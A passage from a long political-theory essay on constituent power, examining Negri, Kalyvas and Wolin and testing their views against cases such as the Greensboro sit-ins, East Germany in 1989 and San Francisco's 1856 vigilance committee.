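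The Italian chapter is about Machiavelli, who thought quarrels between nobles and common people had kept ancient Rome free, and who wanted citizens to form their own militia. The pattern is easy to see in revolutionary France, where the crowds of Paris saved the National Assembly in July 1789, and the Assembly banned workers' associations and strikes in June 1791. In Russia, the workers' councils, or soviets, became instruments of state planning.

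Negri's strangest choice in the American chapter is to take a theory of resistance from John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who defended slavery and the right of states to leave the Union. Calhoun held that a legitimate pact needs the consent of every party able to stop it from working, not just a simple majority, and that a party that cannot agree may withdraw. Negri values this theory because it rests on what the parties can do now rather than on what somebody signed decades earlier.

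The pattern fits these cases, but Negri chose cases in which a revolution had occurred. Switzerland or Sweden would have been a harder test of the thesis, since large social changes there came through parliaments and negotiated settlements. Strikes and protests often lay behind those reforms too, as Negri could reply, but this supports only the narrower claim that popular pressure shapes governments, which few historians would dispute.

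### Harrington and the idea of latency

James Harrington (1611–1677) is Negri's main example of constituent power that survives defeat. In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), written after the English had executed their king, Harrington argued that political power follows the ownership of land. A country will be an absolute monarchy if one man owns most of the land, a mixed monarchy if a nobility does, and a commonwealth if ownership is spread among the people. A government that does not match the distribution of land will not last.

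He used this rule to explain the civil war. The Tudor kings had weakened the great nobles, and Henry VIII had broken up the monasteries, whose land passed to a much larger number of owners. By 1640 the pattern of landownership that had supported the crown was gone. Harrington wrote that the dissolution of the government had caused the war, not the other way round. His remedy was to make the constitution fit the new distribution of land and then keep a few owners from accumulating most of it again. He proposed that nobody should hold land in England worth more than £2,000 a year, that heirs should divide large estates, and that officeholders should rotate. A senate would debate the laws and a popular assembly would vote on them.

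Negri saw this as an attempt to give the revolution a material basis, so that the people who had made it would keep the strength to defend it. The attempt failed, and Hyland summarises the cause as a series of alliances between the gentry and other classes, first small farmers and later industrialists. The monarchy returned in 1660, and the government imprisoned Harrington the following year. Yet Negri concludes that constituent power "can live beyond its own temporal defeat", remaining latent in the unjust world that follows.

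Hyland finds two claims in the word "latency". The first is that the new order owes its existence to the people it now restrains. English history supports this well enough, since Charles II returned without the feudal revenues his father had collected. The second is that those people never stop trying to escape that restraint, and Harrington is weak evidence for this. His book plainly survived him, and John Adams and other Americans learned from it to connect land with political power. This shows that an idea can outlive a defeat, which is different from a population keeping its capacity to act.

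Harrington's own theory also counts against Negri. If popular power depends on widespread ownership, it shrinks when fewer people own land. Over the next century and a half, many English smallholders lost land to enclosure and debt, and with it, by Harrington's rule, the basis of a commonwealth. Harrington also hoped that a well-designed commonwealth might be immortal, and did not want a permanent revolution.

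Negri saw part of the difficulty, and asked whether latency was only a name for a project already used up. His answer relies on what he calls "ontological accumulation", a phrase that Posthegemony picks out from the last chapter. Each uprising changes people, even when they lose, so the next one does not begin from nothing. Someone whose grandparents won the vote, for example, does not think of herself as a subject. This is plausible, but habits of submission can accumulate too, and Negri offers no way to tell which is building up faster.

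### What continual constituent processes would do

In his 2022 interview with the philosopher Gerald Raunig, Negri described constituent power, as lawyers understand it, as the ability to produce a state, continue it and renew it consistently with its past. Courts do much to continue the state by reinterpreting its constitution. Negri's own version of constituent power would begin where representation ends, with society governing itself directly through "productive powers" and "administrative powers", capacities that people had taken out of the state's control.

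In a typical city, for example, voters elect a council, which appoints a board to direct the engineers who run the water supply. Under a continual constituent process, the people who run the system and those who drink the water would decide together how to manage it and what to charge. They could also change how they made these decisions at any time. Hospitals, schools and workplaces would work the same way, and all these arrangements together would be the constitution. Negri saw the closest examples in Latin American movements since the Zapatista uprising in Mexico in the 1990s, including those behind the constitutional changes in Venezuela and Bolivia.

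Lorey, who shares Negri's view, specifies some of the institutions. She proposes councils, "institutions of the common" and dependent mandates, which require delegates to follow the instructions of those who sent them. She puts care for children, the sick and the old at the centre, because she thinks liberal democracies wrongly treat it as a private matter. She also accepts that these bodies would be new forms of constituted power. This makes the proposal more plausible, but it leaves Negri and his opponents with less to disagree about. A council whose delegates are bound by instructions is still an office with rules, and somebody has to decide what happens when the upstream district wants the water that the downstream district needs. The remaining difference is how easily the people affected can change the rules.

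### Whether anyone holds the power now

Hyland admires much of *Insurgencies* but thinks it fails to identify who bears constituent power today. Each historical chapter describes a group that held this power and then lost it. In the last chapter, Negri declares that Marx's theory of the working class as the bearer of constituent power has reached its "historical limit", but he names no successor. Constituent power cannot be its own bearer, because it is a property that some group must have. For Hyland, the bearer is still the proletariat, in the broad sense of everyone with nothing to live on except their ability to work.

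In his later books with the American theorist Michael Hardt, Negri assigned constituent power to the multitude, which now included everyone who contributes to social production, including the "immaterial labour" of people who work with knowledge and communication. He and Hardt admitted, however, that the multitude could not yet act as a political subject. In *Commonwealth* (2009), as Çıdam reports, they wrote that the question of organisation was where they had to prove that the multitude could be revolutionary. Much of their answer was love, which they understood as a force that forms new social bonds without making everyone the same.

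Çıdam finds this appeal to love evasive and gives a good example. Hardt and Negri wrote that at the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization, old oppositions between trade unionists and environmentalists seemed "suddenly to melt away". They described the 2001 protests in Genoa in much the same words. But people had spent months arguing and bargaining to bring such groups together, and attributing the result to love leaves out that work.

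In *Assembly* (2017), Hardt and Negri give a more practical reply. They propose reversing the usual roles, so that movements decide long-term strategy and leaders handle only short-term tactics, for as long as a particular task requires them. Mezzadra reports that after the defeats of the movements of the 2010s, Negri also began to ask how to combine such movements with a "vertical" dimension of organisation. These are sensible responses to failure, but they weaken the original thesis. If someone still has to organise the multitude before it can decide anything, then the people are not always exercising constituent power, and at most the raw material for it is always present.

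### Agamben's objection

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *Homo Sacer* (1995) that Negri's book, despite its historical detail, contains no criterion for telling constituent power from sovereign power. Schmitt had defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, an emergency in which ordinary law no longer applies. Such a sovereign stands outside the law, cannot be limited by it, and does not exhaust his power in any order he creates. Negri describes constituent power in almost the same terms.

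Negri argued in *Insurgencies* that sovereignty appears when constituent power ends and someone fixes its results in place, while constituent power keeps every choice open. Agamben replied with an argument from Aristotle. A builder has the ability to build even when he is not building, so a real capacity includes being able not to use it. Likewise, a ruler who can suspend the law keeps his power over people even when he does nothing. By this reasoning, not adopting a final constitution does not distinguish the multitude from a sovereign.

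In later work, including *The Use of Bodies* (2014), Agamben gave up on constituent power. He thought that any force that overthrows one legal order to found another will produce new rulers, and then a new revolt. He proposed a "destituent" power, which would make law and government inoperative without replacing them. His model was the general strike as the German critic Walter Benjamin understood it, a strike that makes no demands and stops the state from working. Christodoulidis cites the same kind of strike, from the French theorist Georges Sorel, as a model of constituent action. If the same kind of strike can illustrate both ideas, the difference between them must lie in what people do after the strike.

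Hardt and Negri make a similar point in *Commonwealth*, objecting that Agamben's refusal cannot construct an alternative. People who have stopped the state still need water and hospitals. Hardt and Negri propose an institution that stays open to conflict and that its members continually transform. This supplies something like the missing criterion, since power would be constituent as long as the people under it can change it and sovereign once they cannot. This test is better than anything in *Insurgencies*, but it works only if people can check whether they still have that ability. To do so, they would probably need the fixed meetings and reliable counts that Hobbes asked for.

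### Whether latency could ever be shown false

A theory that treats uprisings as open constituent power and quiet years as latent constituent power seems to fit any possible history. One critic, Bob Lumley, mocked Negri's proletariat as "a sort of St George always ready for insurrection". If no period of quiet, however long, could count as evidence against latent constituent power, then calling it latent adds nothing to the observation that people revolt only some of the time.

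Negri's defenders could reply that latency is a claim about dependence and does not predict when anyone will revolt. Hardt and Negri wrote in *Multitude* (2004) that sovereignty crumbles without the active participation of those under it. A regime that lost the cooperation of nearly everyone it ruled, and went on as before, would refute this claim. The workerist premise can also be tested, because historians can date strikes and reorganisations and see which came first.

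Some oil-rich monarchies are close to a counterexample, because their rulers live on exports and hire foreigners to do much of the work and some of the soldiering. Negri would have answered that the foreign workers also belong to the multitude, and that the oil would stay in the ground without them. So the claim still holds, but only because rulers need people to do the work. It would fail in a country where machines did the work and the policing, because the people there would have lost their latent power.

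### Constituent rights

The case for a stable constitution is strongest for minorities. If everything is always open to revision, they have only as much protection as their neighbours feel like giving them that day. Neither Negri's praise of armed struggle in the 1970s nor his use of Calhoun answers this problem. A theory that gives a say to whoever can obstruct a pact excludes people held down by force, such as the enslaved people who made up more than half the population of Calhoun's South Carolina.

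The fullest reply comes from the Swedish scholar Morgan Björö, whose article *Constituent Power, Constituent Rights* (2026) returns to Spinoza's equation of right with power. Negri used that equation to show that nobody can take constituent power away from the multitude, but he did not develop what it implies for rights. Björö argues that if power is inalienable, rights must be too, and that they exist in what people do, whether or not any law recognises them. An earlier article, *Constituent Human Rights* (2025), describes them as rights that social movements create.

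The right to strike shows what he might mean. French workers went on strike for decades while striking was a crime, and parliament legalised strikes in 1864 partly because it could not prevent them, so it seems odd to say that the legislators invented the right. Björö's account also explains how new rights appear, which is difficult to explain if rights are only those on the current list.

Negri's argument explains how people win rights better than how they keep them. If right extends only as far as power, the people with the least power have the fewest rights, though they most need protection. In his master's thesis, Björö (2022) applied the idea to the Capitol Hill Occupied Protest, in which demonstrators against police violence held several blocks of Seattle for about three weeks in June 2020. The demonstrators had reason to distrust the police. But gunmen killed two teenagers in or near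 the zone before the city cleared it, and a right that exists only in a movement's practice is of little use to someone the movement cannot protect.

The open institutions described in *Commonwealth* would help somewhat, since people could build protections into their shared habits and defend them together. Negri could also point out that written constitutions have often failed minorities, as the American one failed enslaved people for more than seventy years. Even so, someone whom a local assembly wants to expel needs a rule that the assembly cannot change the same evening, and an absolute procedure allows no such rule.

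## Kalyvas's argument for popular politics that outlives the founding

Andreas Kalyvas agrees with Negri that a founding does not use up constituent power, but he also wants a constitution that citizens can rely on. He made the case in a 2005 article on popular sovereignty, in the book *Democracy and the Politics of the Extraordinary* and in the 2013 essay *Constituent Power*. The book starts by asking whether a democracy can begin democratically. Kalyvas (2008) thinks political theorists neglect this question because they mostly study democracies that already exist. His answer also shapes his view of what citizens may do after the founding.

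### Founding together

Kalyvas starts from the word "constituent". It comes from the Latin *constituere*, which joins a prefix meaning "together" to a verb meaning "set up", and he takes this to mean that people can only found a political order jointly. In his terms, a general who writes a constitution alone and has his troops enforce it has only given a command, because to constitute is to "co-institute", which requires acting with others.

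The etymology is weak support for this, because in 82 BC the Romans made Sulla dictator to constitute the republic, and he set about it while his men were killing his opponents. The history of the idea supports Kalyvas better. Lawson wrote that a society's common acts are "acts not of a certain part but of the whole". Algernon Sidney, a republican whom Charles II's government executed in 1683, held that people who form a society are equally free to enter it, so none can claim a privilege over the rest. The strongest of the three arguments is moral. If being free means living under one's own laws, Kalyvas reasons, then those who must obey a constitution should have taken part in making it.

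For Kalyvas, success alone does not make anyone a founder. If a group makes a constitution and excludes the people who will live under it, the result is usurpation, however well the constitution works. Guizot had used "usurpation" for the opposite offence. Kalyvas records that in 1830 Guizot compared constituent power to a poison.

Kalyvas had in mind the proposed European constitution and American attempts to set up new regimes abroad. In an older case, American officers drafted Japan's present constitution in about a week in February 1946. A Japanese parliament, elected with women voting for the first time, then debated and amended the draft under occupation, and the country kept the result for decades. The draft was an imposition by Kalyvas's test, but it is harder to say whether the debate made up for that, because he states the test in more than one way.

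At its strictest, Kalyvas's test of legitimacy requires founders to act as equals and exclude nobody. By that standard, nearly everyone who has founded a state was a usurper, including the Americans of 1787, who left out women and the enslaved. Elsewhere he writes that legitimacy depends on how inclusive, free and equal the participation was, so a founding can be more or less legitimate. He also quotes with approval the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who asked only that "some of those who are being governed" take part, since this is enough to tell a founding from a coup. The version by degrees seems the most useful, because it lets us rank the Philadelphia convention above a military junta while acknowledging that the convention was not open to all.

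Any version of the test needs a list of the people who will live under the new order, and the dispute may be entirely about who belongs on it. Jean Cohen (2000), in *Beyond Political Theology*, a reply to an early statement of Kalyvas's theory, asked how "we" can decide democratically who "we" are. In his later essay, Kalyvas argues that a people only forms itself in the act of founding, through promises that its members make to one another. This is a fair answer to Kelsen's doubt that a people could exist before there are rules, but it doesn't answer Cohen's question. In the election of 1918, Sinn Féin, which wanted an Irish republic, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats, while unionists won most of the seats in what became Northern Ireland. The outcome of the same vote therefore depended on where one drew the border.

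No American alive today could have taken part in the founding, and the same is true of later generations under any constitution. Anyone who takes the test seriously therefore has a reason to want participation to continue. Kalyvas describes the early United States as facing a choice between "revolutionary amnesia" and permanent revolution, and he wants to avoid both.

### Three moments, where Bruce Ackerman has two

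Kalyvas divides democratic politics into three moments, a scheme he had already set out in *Carl Schmitt and the Three Moments of Democracy* (2000). The first is the founding, and the second is normal politics under the constitution, which he thinks poorly of. He describes it as run by elites, bureaucrats and "social technicians" while passive citizens attend to their private affairs, in a passage quoted in John Wolfe Ackerman's (2011) review of the book.

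In the third moment, which Kalyvas calls "semi-extraordinary", citizens act together outside official channels on constitutional questions but leave the constitution in place. This should allow "the emulation of the founding experience" within the constitution's limits.

The lunch-counter sit-ins in the American South are a good example. In February 1960 four Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a counter that served only white customers and refused to leave. Tens of thousands of people soon did the same in other towns. No official had asked them to act. They defied local law and appealed to the federal constitution's promise of equal protection, but they did not want to abolish Congress, which banned segregation in restaurants in 1964.

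Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, gives such action no separate place in his theory of "dualist democracy". On his account, American politics runs on two tracks. Most of the time, politicians and interest groups make ordinary laws, and most citizens take little notice. Rarely, a movement persuades the public to take up a fundamental question. After years of argument and more than one election, the people change the higher law, sometimes without following the amendment procedure. His main examples are the founding, the Reconstruction that followed the Civil War and the New Deal of the 1930s. Between these episodes, judges preserve what the people decided. In *The Extra-Institutional Sovereign*, a chapter of his book, Kalyvas finds much the same two tracks in Schmitt, although Ackerman is a liberal and Schmitt had authoritarian preferences.

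Kalyvas objects that this division "cuts off the possible links between normal and extraordinary politics". The division leaves citizens with little to do except vote for a generation or more, and it hides the forms in which constituent power might survive under a constitution. It also makes the rare episodes harder to explain, because it requires people to act together very well with no earlier experience of doing so.

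Bruce Ackerman could reply that his higher track begins long before any law changes. *The Ackermanian Shout* (2014), an essay on the constitutional law blog Balkinization, notes that his third volume treats *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, as a "constitutional signal" that set off a debate among ordinary Americans. This brings Ackerman closer to Kalyvas, but they still differ over movements that fail. Under dualist democracy, a movement that raises a constitutional question and fails leaves the country on its ordinary track, while for Kalyvas it has still kept constituent power in use. If Kalyvas is right that such practice matters, the third moment also answers Hamel's worry that a people which sleeps for years will judge badly when it wakes.

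### What Kalyvas takes from Weber, Schmitt and Arendt

The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) defined charisma as authority that rests on a belief in someone's exceptional gifts, and most readers associate it with prophets and war heroes. Kalyvas also finds a collective form in Weber's studies of religion, in which a group's shared conviction overturns old beliefs and no leader's personal gifts are essential. The American abolitionists were perhaps a movement of this kind. They had many preachers and editors but no single chief, and they changed what many northerners thought about slavery before any amendment could pass. Weber himself finally turned against popular foundings and by 1919 wanted a strong, directly elected president, but Kalyvas drops that conclusion.

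Kalyvas takes from Schmitt the idea that the people remain beside and above the constitution after making it. Andrew Arato (2000) points out that nobody opposed the belief that sovereignty lies in the power to amend more strongly than Schmitt. Kalyvas also credits Schmitt with seeing that a founding needs a second stage to stabilise what the first has created.

This is the riskiest idea Kalyvas borrows from Schmitt, who thought the people outside office express themselves by acclamation, assembling and shouting yes or no. In *Toward a Theory of Democratic Constitutionalism*, another chapter of the book, Kalyvas quotes the legal theorist Stephen Holmes, who considers it "meaningless to speak about popular government" without a legal framework that lets voters form a coherent will. Even scholars who value the concept of constituent power tend to be wary of Schmitt. *Carl Schmitt on the Transformations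 of the People in Modernity*, an article in the Review of Politics, compares Kalyvas with John McCormick and William Scheuerman. All three think democrats need the concept, but only Kalyvas believes Schmitt's version can serve a constitutional democracy in normal times.

Kalyvas relies on Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany, to guard against the dangers in Schmitt's theory. In *On Revolution* (1963), she argued that the Americans founded their republic through promises to one another, made in townships and colonies that already governed themselves, rather than creating it from nothing by an act of will, so radical change could be compatible with legality. But she also thought the new constitution gave citizens too few places to continue acting politically.

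Arendt's first remedy was the council, a body in which anyone who cared about public business could debate and decide it. Her examples, according to Verso's *Radicalising democracy*, were the Paris Commune, the Russian soviets of 1905 and 1917 and the councils of the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Popp-Madsen and Kets, in *Workers' Councils and Radical Democracy*, explain that she linked these bodies to constituent power and saw them as an alternative to representative democracy. *Hannah Arendt, the Council System and Contemporary Political Theory* criticises her for distorting their history by insisting on separating politics from social questions. Many councils spent much of their time on food, wages and running factories, which Arendt regarded as mere administration. If hunger and war brought people to the councils, fewer might take part in a peaceful country.

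Kalyvas finds a more convincing model in Arendt's later writing on civil disobedience. In a 1970 essay, she treated it as the work of organised groups rather than of individuals acting on conscience. She compared these groups to the voluntary associations long common in America, and she wanted the constitution to make room for them. Civil disobedience does not require a permanent assembly. It also allows people to break a particular law in the name of the higher constitution, as the students in Greensboro did, which places their action between obedience and revolution.

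### A constitution that its authors can revise

Kalyvas disagrees with Negri's account of constituent power as an absolute procedure. He argues that constituent power is as much constitutional as revolutionary, because a constitution's authority over ordinary laws depends on it. Suppose a parliament passes a law by a large majority and a court strikes it down under a century-old constitution. For Kalyvas, the constitution should prevail because the people made it, whereas only their representatives made the law. Anyone who believes in constituent power should therefore want to protect the constitution from legislators.

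Kalyvas argues that the people who made a constitution may still change it. He adopts Arendt's term "augmentation" for preserving a founding by adding to it. The amendments that followed the American Civil War are probably the clearest case, since they added equal protection to a constitution that had protected slavery, and the republic continued. Kalyvas praises Condorcet for trying to give this kind of revision a legal form. Condorcet's plan for revolutionary France included recurrent conventions and citizens' initiatives. Wolin, by contrast, thought such forms smother democracy. But Kalyvas does not think legal forms can ever contain all of politics. He writes that constituent power remains "both below and next to the constituted powers".

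Kalyvas's participation test presumably applies to revisions as well as to foundings, but how much it would protect a minority depends on what the majority wants to do. A majority that took the vote away from a minority and then rewrote the constitution would fail the test, but one that let everyone speak and vote, and then closed the schools that taught in the minority's language, would pass. Sieyès could have appealed to natural law in such a case, but Kalyvas cannot, because he thinks people create political authority and nothing outside society supports it. He protects people as participants, which is more than Negri does, but offers little to those who take part and lose.

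### Is ordinary politics really so passive?

John Wolfe Ackerman thinks Kalyvas created the problem that the third moment is supposed to solve. Kalyvas first describes ordinary politics as passive, so that only something extraordinary can interrupt it. The interruption then looks so disruptive that law has to contain it. Containing it risks making citizens passive again, so Kalyvas adds the third moment to make them active again. This moment consists largely of the unruly everyday activity that he left out of ordinary politics at the start.

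The review uses Arendt's work against Kalyvas. She wrote that when people manage to keep alive the power that arises between them as they act, "they are already in the process of foundation". She called every act a miracle, in the sense that nobody could have expected it, and said that such miracles happen all the time. On this reading, tenants who form an association are doing what the American founders did, on a smaller scale. John Wolfe Ackerman also traces her disagreement with Schmitt to her 1929 dissertation on Augustine, where she argued that a single sovereign order which decides for everyone prevents people from meeting one another and judging for themselves. If so, she cannot correct Schmitt's theory of the sovereign people in the way Kalyvas needs, because she did not want a sovereign at all.

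This is persuasive as a reading of Arendt, but Kalyvas's picture of normal politics as passive is close to caricature. Before 1954, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People spent decades recruiting members, lobbying Congress and bringing the lawsuits that led to *Brown*, and it worked almost entirely through official channels.

But Kalyvas set out to build a theory, and it can survive his being wrong about Arendt. He could admit that ordinary politics is often lively and define the third moment by what people are arguing about. Tenants who want a landlord to mend the roof would then be engaged in ordinary politics, while tenants who break the law to demand a constitutional right to housing would not. He would have to give up the word "moment", since both kinds of politics can happen in the same week. The change would also weaken his claim that normal politics needs rescuing.

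John Wolfe Ackerman's alternative also has a drawback. If every new association is the same kind of beginning as the founding in 1787, constituent power covers most of public life, and we need another name for the power to replace a constitution. Negri's account of cooperation at work has the same difficulty.

### Telling the people from an organised minority

Observers can apply the participation test to a founding fairly easily, because they can see who was on the electoral roll, how many voted and whether opponents could campaign. The test is harder to apply to a third moment, which happens outside official channels and so has no roll. Judged by numbers alone, the civil rights movement was a well-organised minority. Perhaps 70,000 people took part in the sit-ins during the first year and a half, in a country of 180 million. In a 1961 poll, most Americans disapproved of the Freedom Riders,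 who challenged segregation on interstate buses.

The Anti-Saloon League campaigned to ban alcohol in the United States. Its leaders openly explained that they delivered a small bloc of votes to whichever candidate would support a ban, which let them decide close races without a majority. State legislatures completed the ratification of Prohibition in 1919. Voters finally had a direct say in 1933, when they chose delegates to state conventions on repeal, and they rejected Prohibition by a wide margin. Someone watching a temperance parade in 1915 could hardly have known whether it reflected a broad popular movement or the work of a lobby.

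In 2000, Cohen warned Kalyvas that if the people are a single subject with a single will, a minority can always claim to express that will better than the majority, because the majority may have been deceived. In practice, control over the means of shaping opinion then becomes decisive, and some leader will eventually announce that he is the constituent power. *The Ackermanian Shout* raises a similar problem for Bruce Ackerman. If a landmark statute can transform the constitution without a formal amendment, it is not obvious why a presidential decree that enough people acclaim could not do the same.

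The participation test lets Kalyvas reject acclamation of a decreed text as a way of making a constitution, whatever else he takes from Schmitt. The crowd that shouts its approval had no hand in writing the text, and those who stayed away had no part in it at all. The test is less useful for judging a small, sincere movement that runs itself democratically, because its members may treat one another as equals even though the rest of the country has not joined.

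One way to repair the theory would be to treat everything that happens in a third moment as a proposal. The students in Greensboro pressed the country to decide rather than legislating for North Carolina themselves, and Congress and the voters could have refused. On this view, a minority may propose any change, but everyone affected must have a say before it takes effect, and an observer should ask whether the movement would accept defeat. Kalyvas would then have to concede most of what Cohen wanted, since she held that even constituent power needs procedures and constituted bodies to be more than a plebiscite.

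The repair fails where rulers do not allow free elections. In September 1989 New Forum, an East German opposition group, applied to register as an association under the country's own constitution, and the government refused. The following month crowds in Leipzig chanted "We are the people", though most of the country's 16 million people had stayed at home. Nobody could have checked then whether the crowds spoke for the rest. In the first free election, in March 1990, 93 per cent of the electorate voted. New Forum's alliance won less than 3 per cent of the vote, while nearly half the voters backed an alliance that promised quick union with West Germany, which many of New Forum's founders had opposed. The crowds had been right that the government did not speak for the people, but the activists who had first organised against it did not speak for them either.

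## Wolin's argument that democracy exists only in episodes

Sheldon Wolin (1922–2015) thought that the peoples of Eastern Europe had democracy during their revolutions in 1989 and began to lose it once they had won. His 1994 essay *Norm and Form* (published in Persian in 2026 as *نُرم و فُرم*) opens with this change. During the revolutions, workers, teachers, artists, students and religious dissenters ran their own groups, more or less as equals. Afterwards, organised parties, professional politicians and economic interest groups took over, and International Monetary Fund officials announced that solidarity was no longer the issue.

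The East German election of March 1990 is a problem for this view, since far more people voted than had ever marched. Wolin could reply that the voters only chose among programmes that party leaders had written, whereas the marchers decided for themselves what to demand. His theory depends on that difference mattering more than how many people took part.

### Politics and the political

Wolin explained the distinction behind this judgement in "Fugitive Democracy", another 1994 essay, which later gave its name to a collection of his work. By "politics" he meant the constant competition, mostly between organised groups of unequal strength, for the resources that public authorities control. By "the political" he meant the rare moments when people who differ in many ways use their combined power for the good of them all. He thought democracy existed only in these moments. In an earlier essay,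 which Vega (2016) quotes in *Sheldon Wolin's (In)Vocations*, he called the member of an interest group a "groupie", who never gets beyond "unreflective self-interest". A citizen, in his view, has to learn to think about what people have in common.

Wolin's examples of common concerns were often modest. *Fugitive Sovereignty* (Yang, 2024) quotes a list that includes better schools, safer water and controls on toxic waste. Love Canal, a neighbourhood next to a chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, shows how hard it can be to separate such concerns from self-interest. In 1978 residents began campaigning for the government to buy their homes, which is a claim on public resources. In May 1980 some of them held two federal officials in a house for several hours, and two days later President Carter agreed to help move hundreds of families. That December, Congress passed a law to clean up such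 sites across the country. The residents still wanted to be paid for their houses, but they had also taken up a danger that other towns shared. Wolin's contrast therefore seems more useful for describing what people are doing at a given moment than for sorting whole campaigns into two kinds.

### Why Wolin thought constitutions limit democracy

Plato, Aristotle and Polybius all distrusted democracy, and Wolin argued that Greek thinkers developed the theory of constitutions largely to contain it. A constitution in their sense sets the qualifications for each office, and any political action outside its rules counts as improper or unlawful. It therefore limits in advance what the common people may do. As Basnett (2020) explains in *From 'fugitive democracy' to 'fugitive justice'*, Wolin considered "constitutional democracy" a contradiction in terms, an idea "designed not to realize democracy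 but to reconstitute it" and so to repress it.

Once a constitution is in force, the restriction comes to look reasonable. People who hold office for years become better at it than those who never do. The superiority that the "best men" first claimed becomes a real gap in knowledge between professionals and citizens, and that gap becomes a reason to leave matters to the professionals. The Athenians kept the gap small by filling most offices by lot for one-year terms and by paying citizens to serve, an arrangement Wolin called "rational disorganization".

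Wolin thought that even Athens eventually settled down. After two oligarchic coups, the Athenians restored their democracy in 403 BC. They refused to limit citizenship to landowners, but they also refused to extend it to slaves who had helped bring down the oligarchs. Wolin took both decisions as evidence that their democracy had stopped growing. Its institutions lasted until the Macedonian victory of 322 BC, and the common people kept their political rights. But expert politicians became more important, and a citizen who proposed a measure contrary to existing law ran serious risks. Several modern historians describe these changes as progress towards an orderly democracy. Wolin accepted most of their facts but saw the changes as a decline in democracy.

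The Athenian assembly's treatment of eight generals in 406 BC supports the historians. It condemned them to death in a single vote, although Athenian law entitled them to separate trials, and the crowd forced a citizen who challenged the motion as illegal to back down. The Athenians soon regretted it. A rule that deters some people from proposing motions may be worth having if it also protects people from decisions like that one. Wolin's account explains who shares in power much better than it explains what they may do to one another with it.

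Wolin thought that in modern countries, large states and corporations absorb most of the popular energy that constitutions leave free. The needs of big companies, and of a state that works closely with them, limit what citizens can decide. Even the New Deal, which social democrats admire, brought professional management into American government. *Sheldon Wolin and Inverted Totalitarianism* (Common Dreams, 2015) reports a 2014 interview in which he said that Americans had "politics all the time", but "a politics that is not political", and gave their endless election campaigns as an example. He was less hostile to the welfare state than these criticisms suggest. Basnett points out that he thought its benefits might help people take part in politics, as pay had in Athens.

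### How democracy returns

In a passage that Yang quotes, Wolin wrote that democracy is "doomed to succeed only temporarily" but can recur "as long as the memory of the political survives". Constitutions that exclude people give them shared grievances, so there is usually a reason for another attempt. But people also need to know how to act together, and Wolin thought they learned this locally. Athenians gained experience in local institutions before serving in the central ones. According to Basnett, Wolin traced their political education to such acts as interceding for people threatened with slavery and answering the call for witnesses to a crime.

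Poland is a good example of how the memory of one protest can shape a later one. In December 1970 soldiers shot striking workers in Gdańsk and other ports. When the Lenin Shipyard went on strike in August 1980, the workers asked for a monument to the dead. They also stayed inside the yard, because marching out had got workers killed in 1970. The trade union Solidarity grew out of the 1980 strike.

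For Wolin, only memory and local habits connect one episode to the next. Like Negri, he drew on Spinoza's idea of the multitude, but he did not believe that a continuous force was at work beneath events. Yang reads him as holding that making a constitution exhausts constituent power, which later re-emerges unpredictably. Its return is not guaranteed, since Wolin thought people could lose the political way of living, and periodically did. His theory is gloomier than Negri's but easier to check, because historians can ask whether people who rose up had earlier practice to draw on, and whether places without any stayed quiet.

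Wolin also differs from Locke, who let the people act only after their rulers had forfeited authority. The Love Canal families did not think that the US government had dissolved, and neither did most of the students in Berkeley's Free Speech Movement of 1964. *Sheldon Wolin and Democracy* (Cane, 2018) recounts how that movement inspired Wolin's later ideas. Because Wolin does not require a dissolution, most of what he calls democracy leaves the constitution in place, and only the largest of his episodes involve constituent power. He did want change on that scale, and wrote of "a long revolution, aimed at deconstituting the present structure of power".

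### Whether people outside institutions have any power

Critics of Wolin's hostility to institutions include George Kateb, an American political theorist, and Andreas Kalyvas. In a passage that Vega quotes, Kalyvas complains that Wolin's "transgressive" democracy has no connection to "rules, procedures, or norms". Kalyvas's own third moment keeps popular action within a constitution. Kateb also thinks that Wolin treats inequality as a wound that "nothing formal or moderate or limited can heal". If Kateb is right, it is hard to see what reform could have satisfied Wolin.

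Basnett gives the clearest version of the objection about power, which is that a democracy outside state institutions is a contradiction in terms. The word "democracy" joins the Greek words for "people" and "power", and because state institutions hold most political power today, a people that stays outside them has very little.

Basnett's answer to the objection starts with lot and rotation, two institutions that prevented officials from becoming a separate class. Wolin therefore had no need to reject institutions altogether. Basnett then borrows Aristotle's idea that citizens' habits and their institutions shape each other, and proposes "fugitive justice", which means building habits of resisting unequal power, along with laws and institutions that support those habits.

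His main example is Chile under Salvador Allende, the socialist who became president in 1970. Residents of some neighbourhoods set up courts where lay people settled local disputes, and the residents organised enforcement. The state's mix of support and criticism helped stop any one group from taking control of the courts. The courts gave poor people some power against landlords, business owners and officials. But opponents within the state kept the courts from becoming permanent, and the army overthrew Allende in 1973.

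Basnett concludes that popular movements are in mortal danger when they are cut off from institutional power. The same events could also support Wolin's view, since the courts had help only while sympathizers held part of the state. The Chilean case supports the claim that institutions can assist democratic action, but gives little reason to think they can preserve it.

### The frontier vigilantes

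*Democracy on the lam* (2012) tests Wolin's theory on the vigilantes of the American West between 1850 and 1900. They seem to fit his description, because they were ordinary citizens with a shared grievance who jointly interrupted the normal course of law. The article finds potentially legalistic patterns in what they did. It rejects Wolin's wholesale dismissal of constitutionalism and warns against fetishizing action outside official channels.

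San Francisco's Committee of Vigilance of 1856 illustrates both points. Its several thousand members adopted a written constitution, formed an executive committee, held trials and hanged four men. The committee then disbanded with a parade, and its supporters organised a party that ran the city for about a decade. People who had bypassed the law thus rebuilt a version of it almost at once, which is a difficulty for the view that democracy and constitutional form are opposites. Merchants led the committee, and many of those it banished were Irish Catholics who worked for a rival party.

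Wolin could answer that the merchants were pursuing their own interests, so the committee belonged to politics and not to the political. That seems right, but it means that seeing a crowd set the law aside is not enough to recognise a democratic moment. Somebody has to judge whether the cause was a common one, and the banished men would have judged differently from the committee. Wolin also cannot exclude the vigilantes for using force, because, as Basnett notes, he listed "relying on violence" to redress wrongs among the ways the Athenian people educated itself.

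### Yang's comparison with Schmitt

Yang compares Wolin with Schmitt, much as Agamben compared Negri with Schmitt. Schmitt looked for sovereignty in the exception, and Wolin looked for democracy in breaks with the established order. Schmitt wanted to keep the state stable, while Wolin wanted to disrupt it. But Yang argues that they were deeply alike in that both despaired of improving existing institutions and placed their hopes in a decisive conflict.

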